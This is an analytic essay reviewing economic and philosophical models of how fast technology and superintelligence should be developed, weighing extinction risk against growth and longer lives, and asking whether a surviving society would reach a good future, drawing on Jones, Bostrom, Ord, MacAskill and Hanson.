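The most serious difficulty is transition risk, the danger that each new technology may bring with it. Developing the same technologies faster doesn't remove any of these dangers. In an earlier model, the economist Charles Jones compared invention to Russian roulette. If each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous, the total risk depends only on the number of pulls, so speed makes no difference. Speed raises the total risk if haste makes each pull more dangerous. For example, if doubling the pace of invention makes each year four times as dangerous, reaching the same level of technology takes half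 as many years, but the total risk doubles.

A good safety policy can soften this effect, because people have more reason to protect themselves when they face more danger at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that under optimal policy, faster progress can lower transition risk even where it would otherwise raise it. But their formula assumes that one safety measure protects people from many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new diseases does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory has to buy its own. They offer this part of their analysis as a limited illustration, and conclude that faster progress could either raise or lower transition risk.

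In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on the growth rate that minimizes total risk, and conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, Web Smith took this to mean that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk. That goes too far, because the safest growth rate could be above zero and still be lower than today's.

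Suppose that doubling the speed of progress halves exposure risk and doubles the risk from haste. The table shows the sum of the two risks for two imaginary worlds. At today's speed, exposure risk is 4% and the risk from haste is 1% in the first world, and these figures are reversed in the second.

| Speed of progress | Total risk where exposure is the main danger | Total risk where haste is the main danger |
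| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of today's | 8.5% | 4% |
| Today's | 5% | 5% |
| Twice today's | 4% | 8.5% |

Stopping completely would be disastrous in both worlds, since the exposure would never end. The best pace of progress is double the current pace in the first world and half of it in the second. We can't determine from the model which world we live in. The first seems more likely for nuclear weapons, because they already exist. The second seems more likely for superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet and most of the danger comes from building it before anyone can control it.

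### How much risk growth is worth

People may reasonably accept some extra risk in return for a better life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the growth that AI could bring.

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. People should keep using the AI until that multiple rises to 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. After that, life is too valuable to risk for more growth.

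The answer depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the growth rate divided by the risk is then only 5, which is less than 6.

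The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is greater than 1. Suppose γ is 2 and a year of life today is worth six units of wellbeing. On Jones's scale, a year with infinite wealth would be worth seven. Losing one year in seven would cancel that gain, which suggests that people should accept a risk of up to 14%. But ordinary growth would bring much of the gain anyway, so in his second model the limit is only about 7%.

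In that second model, people take a single risk, when they first use the AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that Jones's calculations would justify accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and lives twice as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

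Longer lives change the answer far more than greater wealth does, except when γ is close to 1. Someone who is already rich gains little from another million dollars, but a second century of life may be worth about as much as the first. In this example, AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

If AI brings only wealth, people who care more about future generations should accept less risk, because they would be risking more lives. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, Jones's limit on acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when he discounts the future less. If AI also makes lives longer, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would benefit.

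That last figure is much less persuasive than it looks, because Jones compares using the AI with never using it and assumes that without it people would go on dying at today's rate forever. If doctors could double lifespans a century later by some safer method, most future generations would get the longer lives anyway. Accepting a 91% chance of extinction would then mean risking nearly everyone who might ever live for the sake of the next few generations.

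Jones himself mentions a related gap, which is that people might do better to delay the AI until safety research has reduced the risk. A forum post that extends his model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the choice to pause. After correcting the code in August 2025, its author found that pausing was best in some cases.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reasoned that Americans each behave as if avoiding a 1% chance of death were worth about $100,000, more than a year's output per person. If the danger from AI falls within the next 20 years, spending 5% of national output every year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% is worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

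Jones's results also make it harder to combine two common arguments for speed: that growth will make people cautious, and that the riches from AI justify a large gamble with extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth leads to lasting safety only if γ is greater than 1. But in that case extra wealth soon stops adding much to wellbeing and doesn't justify a large risk, though longer lives could still justify one.

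### Bringing progress forward or changing its course

Ord asks what progress is worth over humanity's whole future. If advancing everything by a year also brings the end a year closer, he thinks a world that keeps improving would reach its best years sooner but lose one good early year overall.

Suppose, for example, that humanity has 100 years left, that the first year is worth 100, and that each year is worth one more than the year before, so the last is worth 199.

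| Change | Total value of the 100 years | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14,950 | |
| Everything happens a year earlier, but the end date stays the same | 15,050 | +100 |
| Everything happens a year earlier, including the end | 14,850 | −100 |
| Every year is 1% better | about 15,100 | about +150 |

The longer humanity's future lasts, the more it matters to make every year better rather than just advance progress. If humanity has a million years left, advancing progress by a year gains at most one extra year at the level humanity finally reaches. Making every year 1% better gains as much as 10,000 average years. This is why Ord separates changes that alter humanity's trajectory, such as better values or a lower risk of extinction, from changes that only make the same progress happen earlier.

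Whether faster progress would change when humanity ends depends on what ends it. Human progress doesn't affect when the Sun will burn out or when a supervolcano may erupt. But if civilisation ends because it uses up its resources, collapses under its own bureaucracy or fights a nuclear war, faster progress may bring that end closer. Ord argues that historians can prove that progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it has also shortened humanity's future. He says he isn't arguing that progress is bad.

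He thinks economists have missed this because their models often let progress continue forever. In those models, each generation gets the better conditions that the next would have had, and there is no last generation to bear the loss. He finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme. Some models avoid the problem by giving less weight to later wellbeing, but then the case for progress amounts to a preference for having benefits sooner.

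Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a possibility between Ord's two cases, in which faster progress changes the chance that civilisation ends early. If their simulation is right, a ten-year leap adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival. In a future of a million years, that adds about 7,000 years on average, far more than the benefit of having everything ten years sooner. If haste instead lowered the chance of survival by the same amount, the loss would be just as large, so the effect on risk matters much more than how soon people receive the benefits.

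Ord also argues that if advancing everything would do harm but advancing some parts would help, then advancing the remaining parts must do even more harm than advancing everything. This is awkward for people who want to speed up only the good kinds of progress. He suspects that the helpful parts may be moral and institutional progress, and that people might even need to delay science, technology and economic growth, which would be a much larger slowdown than most advocates of restraint want.

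### Why Bostrom gives two kinds of advice

Nick Bostrom has written two papers, 23 years apart, that seem to disagree about how fast technology should advance. In *Astronomical waste* (2003), he argued that advanced technology could let an enormous number of people live happy lives across the reachable universe, and that each year of delay prevents some of those lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should aim for safety instead of speed.

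He compares the two losses. If humanity could use the resources of space for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future. A one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction would lose ten million times as much on average. Anyone who counts all possible future people should therefore accept a very long delay for even a small gain in safety.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A dying patient may sensibly choose an operation that could kill her because, unlike a healthy person playing Russian roulette, she isn't risking a life she could otherwise keep. Everyone alive today will die of ageing or something else unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might improve it.

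In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left to live without superintelligence and might have 1,400 with it. Since 40 is about 3% of 1,400, they would live longer on average even if the chance of disaster were as high as 97%. High risks are often still worth taking in his fuller models, which allow for safety research, a better quality of life, and the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. Giving more weight to the worst-off favors developing superintelligence even sooner.

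For many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the passage where he calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because researchers can probably learn most about safety once they have the system to study.

How long to delay a superintelligence depends on whose losses count. Suppose a finished superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A year of safety work would cut this by two percentage points, a second year by one, a third by half a point, and so on. If the superintelligence works, it will end ageing, so each year of delay means more deaths from ageing. People should keep waiting until another year of delay would cause greater losses than the safety work would prevent.

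| Who counts | What a year's wait costs | How long to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An 80-year-old | A chance of dying of about 5% | Not at all |
| Everyone alive now | About 0.75% of them die | 2 years |
| A 20-year-old | A chance of dying of about 0.1% | 5 years |
| Everyone who could live in the next billion years | A billionth of the future | 25 years |

All four rows use the same facts about AI. The advice differs because a year is a large part of the time an old person has left but a tiny part of humanity's possible future. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation until superintelligence removed them, the wait in the last row would fall from 25 years to five. So even someone who cares mainly about distant generations has a reason not to wait too long, which is that waiting prolongs humanity's exposure to those dangers, not that it postpones happy lives.

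Bostrom's 2026 argument adds up years of life. The calculation that allows a 97% chance of killing everyone would also allow killing 97% of the world's people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. The calculation leaves out people's right not to die for someone else's benefit, and nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk.

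It also leaves out much of what people alive today want. Many would give up years of their own lives to protect their children, and many care whether humanity continues after them. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that out because the paper was already long. He adds that judging the best timing overall would require considering other factors. A reply on LessWrong describes the focus on existing people as one possible part of a more plausible moral view.

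In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that the race affects his chances of surviving to 65, so he objects as one of the people whose interests Bostrom set out to serve. His objection is partly unfair, because the paper recommends a pause, but he is right to worry about how people will use it, since a company could quote the high acceptable risks and leave out the pause.

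The people who decide when to release superintelligence may also consider fewer people's lives than Bostrom does. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then not reduce the total risk, because such people might respond by releasing superintelligence sooner. An ageing ruler who cared only about himself would have little reason to wait even one year, although most of the people he put at risk would be much younger.

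## Whether a society that avoids the traps ends up somewhere good

William MacAskill thinks a society could waste most of its potential even if it builds superintelligence safely, no tyrant takes over, and it stays free to change direction. Most people in this debate would call meeting those conditions a success. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) begins a series of essays that separates two goals. "Surviving" means avoiding extinction and any other catastrophe this century that would leave the future worth roughly nothing. "Flourishing" is how good the future is if people survive, as a share of the best they could feasibly achieve.

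### Surviving and flourishing

*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) models the expected value of the future as roughly the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future given survival. In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80% and the future given survival is worth 10% of the best feasible one, so the expected value is 8% of the best.

If society has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving society would achieve 10% of the value of the best future, the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Ensuring that any surviving society reached the best future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as large, as MacAskill says. He is also right that improving a surviving society's future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good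 as removing all the risk to survival, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

The multiple depends heavily on the assumed 10%. The table keeps the chance of survival at 80%.

| Value of the future if people survive | Loss from falling short, as a multiple of the loss from not surviving |
| --- | --- |
| 1% of the best | 396 |
| 5% | 76 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.4 |

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay in the series, reports that MacAskill's own estimate was once below 1%, then rose to nearly 10%, and is now 5 to 10%.

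The factor of 36 also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. In MacAskill's example, an extra percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points to the expected value, and an extra point of quality adds 0.8. Work on survival is therefore still the better choice if a point of survival is more than eight times as easy to gain. MacAskill concedes that flourishing is probably harder to influence and claims only that the two goals are of roughly similar priority, which is far more modest than a factor of 36 and easier to defend. He also argues that fewer people work on flourishing, since almost everyone has selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

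### How one mistake could waste a good future

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends the low estimate. It measures a future's value by comparing it with gambles between extinction, worth 0, and the best feasible future, worth 1. On this measure, people should give up a future worth 0.1 for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction.

Few people would take that gamble if they could instead be certain of getting what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "common-sense utopia". In this future, a hundred billion happy people live as they like, war has ended, nature has recovered and very little suffering remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their view is not intuitively obvious, and they argue for it by describing moral errors that could spoil such a world without its inhabitants noticing.

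A society that avoids the traps could still go wrong in how it treats digital minds. Suppose there are 99 conscious digital workers for every human, and companies own them as they own software today. If every human life goes perfectly but the digital lives have no value, society achieves only 1% of what it could have if all of them had flourished. This could happen even if the workers don't suffer, and engineers might design them never to complain. Giving them full rights could also be a mistake. They would soon outvote humans, and if human values have some special importance, most of what matters might disappear. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

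People could make an equally serious mistake about wellbeing. If only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation devoted to art and discovery wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss, whereas a galaxy full of blissful machines is nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several such factors. A society that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth averages 0.74, but the product of its scores is only 0.07. If each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum.

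This result assumes that the factors are independent, which they probably aren't. A society that thinks carefully about animals is more likely to think carefully about digital minds. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 17%. And if the factors should be added rather than multiplied, a single failure could reduce the total by at most a fifth.

### Which theories of value demand so much

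Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standard, and "easygoing" if many do.

| Theory | What a mostly great future needs | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value grows in proportion to the resources people use well | Almost ideal use of nearly all 20 billion galaxies that people could affect | Fussy |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Much the same, because humanity's part is too small for the limit to matter | Fussy |
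| The value humanity adds has a limit, and good and bad count separately | Almost no suffering anywhere, since one miserable solar system could cost half the value | Fussy |
| The value humanity adds has a limit, and people subtract the bad from the good first | A good overall balance, even with many flaws | Easygoing |

They find the easygoing theory implausible because it implies that a future with a million galaxies of joy and a million of equal misery is worth nothing overall, but that adding one more happy solar system would make it mostly great.

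The first theory has a consequence at least as strange. Its supporters should prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such theories "can seem fanatical". Anyone who would refuse the gamble has good reason to doubt the theory, and therefore to doubt that a pleasant future falls so far short of the best one.

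They also consider someone who thinks three theories are equally likely, under which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.01%, 80% and 80% as much as the best future. A simple average is about 53%. If the future were worth that much given survival, MacAskill's factor of 36 would fall to about 3.5. The two philosophers reject this method because the weight it gives each theory depends on the size of the universe, and they favour methods that give the first theory more influence. The low estimate therefore relies on a theory many people would find extreme, and on a disputed way of accounting for doubt about that theory.

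### Whether people would agree

Even if few futures are close to the best, people might reach one by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes because they deliberately look for arrangements that do. Forethought asks whether most people, given time and superintelligent advice, would come to the correct moral view and act on it.

According to the essay, a society that avoids the traps is still unlikely to end up somewhere good. People today agree about health, wealth and freedom largely because these help with almost any aim. When technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, a life designed for maximum pleasure may look nothing like one designed for achievement. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people might choose ones that share their opinions, as politicians do with their advisers.

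If there are objective moral truths, they may require things that most people find alien. People might learn these truths and not care, or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, nothing guarantees that people who start with different moral views will come to agree. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

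This is a persuasive case against exact agreement, but people need exact agreement only if the fussy theories are right. By an easygoing standard, a rough consensus against cruelty and poverty might be enough.

Wealth might make people more generous, since someone who has everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

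### Trade between people who disagree

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia, and 1% want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could also agree to create beings who have both.

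Trade helps much less when everyone wants as much as possible of the same thing. If two religions each want every galaxy for the worship of their own god, neither has much to offer the other. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, argues that such groups can still gain by specialising. One might design better spacecraft and the other better computers, so that together they reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. This is true, but a group that starts with 1% of the galaxies might still end up with only about 1% of a larger total.

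Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and bad things counted 100 times as heavily as good ones, the harm would cancel all the good from the other 99%.

A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that some hedonists might consider the best goods money can buy. If only a few people hold power, it is also less likely that any of them will bring the right values to the bargaining.

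### Moral progress and the correction of errors

History gives some reason for optimism. In 1700 slavery was legal in much of the world and women could vote almost nowhere. No government now defends slavery, and most dictators at least pretend to hold fair elections. If people have corrected such large errors before, they may correct the next ones too.

Forethought considers past moral progress weak evidence that the future will be good. People judge the past by present values, so they would probably see progress wherever history had led. The causes of that progress may also not last. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies grow, they could lose that advantage when human work no longer has economic value. And many reforms came about because the victims demanded them, which the roughly 200 million chickens people kill each day cannot do.

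The point about present values is the least convincing, because enslaved people hated slavery long before modern liberalism. The point about victims is much stronger, though people do sometimes help those who can't speak for themselves, as when Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. But factory farming grew enormously over the next two centuries, which suggests that people often put cheap food ahead of their sympathy for animals. Digital minds could be in an even worse position than farmed animals if they were designed never to complain.

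Goldstein and Salib rely more on institutions than on better values. In a democracy, voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real pressures on workers' wages but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states. They also think that people who isolate themselves to avoid moral arguments can keep their beliefs but won't win converts, and that anyone who goes out to preach to others may hear something that changes his mind.

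Elections correct the errors that voters feel, but they are much less reliable when the victims have no vote. If digital minds could vote, however, a rich man could win elections by copying himself. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AIs' total share of the vote, or excluding AIs built to obey a particular person. These rules would protect human voters, but they would also make it harder for digital minds to get their mistreatment corrected.

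Goldstein and Salib also point out that the prospect of a disappointing future is not reason enough to abandon free institutions. Suppose a well-meaning group could seize power with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the best possible one. The attempt would be worth 10% on average, far less than a free society certain to reach 45%. MacAskill isn't proposing a coup, and Goldstein and Salib note that many of his practical suggestions are liberal, such as preventing coups and extending the rule of law to space.

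### Markets as the best route

A bolder form of the argument is that markets could find the best future by themselves. Governments would make sure that several superintelligences competed, tax any harm they did to others, and let people trade.

Supporters appeal to two theorems of welfare economics. The first is that competitive markets without failures lead to a "Pareto efficient" outcome, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The second is that, under further conditions, markets can reach any such outcome from the right starting distribution of wealth.

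An efficient outcome can still be terrible. Suppose ten people have 100 loaves of bread and nothing else to trade. One person owns 91 loaves and the others have one each. This is efficient, because nobody can get another loaf unless someone gives one up. But if each person's wellbeing is proportional to the square root of the loaves they have, sharing the bread equally would raise total wellbeing by about 70%. The market can't bring this about, because the nine poor people have nothing to offer for the extra bread.

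The theorems also depend on conditions that powerful AI might break.

| Condition | How it could fail | Goldstein and Salib's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can control prices | The first company to reach resources in space might own most of them | Trade moves resources to better users, and governments can break up monopolies |
| Prices include harm to others | A reckless AI project could endanger people who never agreed to it | AI may make harm easier to measure and tax |
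| Deals are cheap and people know what they are buying | AI sellers might mislead human buyers | AI can check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts |
| Someone pays for benefits to later generations | People who don't yet exist can't buy anything | People who expect to live for millennia will care more about the distant future |

These answers work well for most ordinary goods. They work less well for the largest dangers, because nobody could collect a tax or enforce legal liability after human extinction. The US government could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because it was much stronger than the company. It might not be stronger than a company that owned the only superintelligence.

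Competition also doesn't determine who owns what at the start. Goldstein and Salib argue that early owners often lose their dominance, as John D. Rockefeller's oil empire did. But an owner who sells a galaxy to someone who can use it better keeps the payment, so the sale may not make wealth more equal. Goldstein and Salib rely on taxes and transfers to correct this. They think voters in a democracy could even expropriate a single company that owned all the AI workers. That would work only while soldiers and officials, or the machines that had replaced them, still obeyed the elected government.

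The theorems also cover only what traders want and can pay for. Chickens and digital minds owned by companies have no money, so their own preferences don't count. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights to AIs that have their own goals, which would let some digital minds trade for themselves. They also define welfare as people getting what they want, and acknowledge that permanent lock-in of bad values would be more worrying if welfare consists of pleasure, friendship or other objective goods. Their argument for markets therefore assumes an answer to the question of what welfare is, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could get disastrously wrong.

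### Values that drift

Goldstein and Salib expect open debate to improve people's values if it favours true ideas over ideas that merely spread well. Robin Hanson thinks modern societies have lost much of what used to keep their values from drifting.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that cultures stay healthy through a kind of natural selection, which needs many different cultures, strong pressure on those that fail, and fairly slow change. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. If one adopted harmful customs, war, famine or disease might destroy it, and its neighbours would replace it. Today one elite culture influences almost everyone, activists change its norms quickly, and peace and wealth keep failing cultures alive. Companies still compete, so technology improves, but the norms everyone shares can drift in harmful directions. According to *Trying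 to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk he gave in 2024, Hanson thinks competition between cultures matters more than change within them, just as he thinks competition between species matters more than evolution within one.

Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. If they keep falling, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would then take over within a few centuries. A group of 400,000 people, roughly the number of Amish in North America, would grow to 13 billion in 300 years if it doubled every 20 years. But it would have to sustain that growth for the whole period and keep nearly all its children in the group.

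Hanson's other evidence is weaker. He suggests that drug addiction, mental illness and excessive regulation may also be signs of drift, but each has many other possible causes. "Maladaptive" also means unlikely to last, which is not the same as bad. Hanson replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so people who want their descendants to achieve anything need those descendants to exist. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't show which values deserve to survive.

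His argument is still a serious problem for anyone who expects an open society to preserve people's current values. Values can drift when selection is weak, and strong selection favors whatever multiplies most successfully, as in Verdon's argument about fitness, which may not include personal freedom or kindness to animals. Hanson says that dividing the world into small, isolated cultures might restore selection, as might a return of war, poverty and disease, but he acknowledges that these remedies would have very serious drawbacks.

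Selection could also favour better values. Forethought notes that people who care about future generations may save more, and so come to own a larger share of the world's wealth. MacAskill's case for investing instead of spending relied on the same slow compounding of wealth. But people also save for selfish reasons or to promote a mistaken ideology, and selection would take centuries, which is too late if people divide up the galaxy this century.
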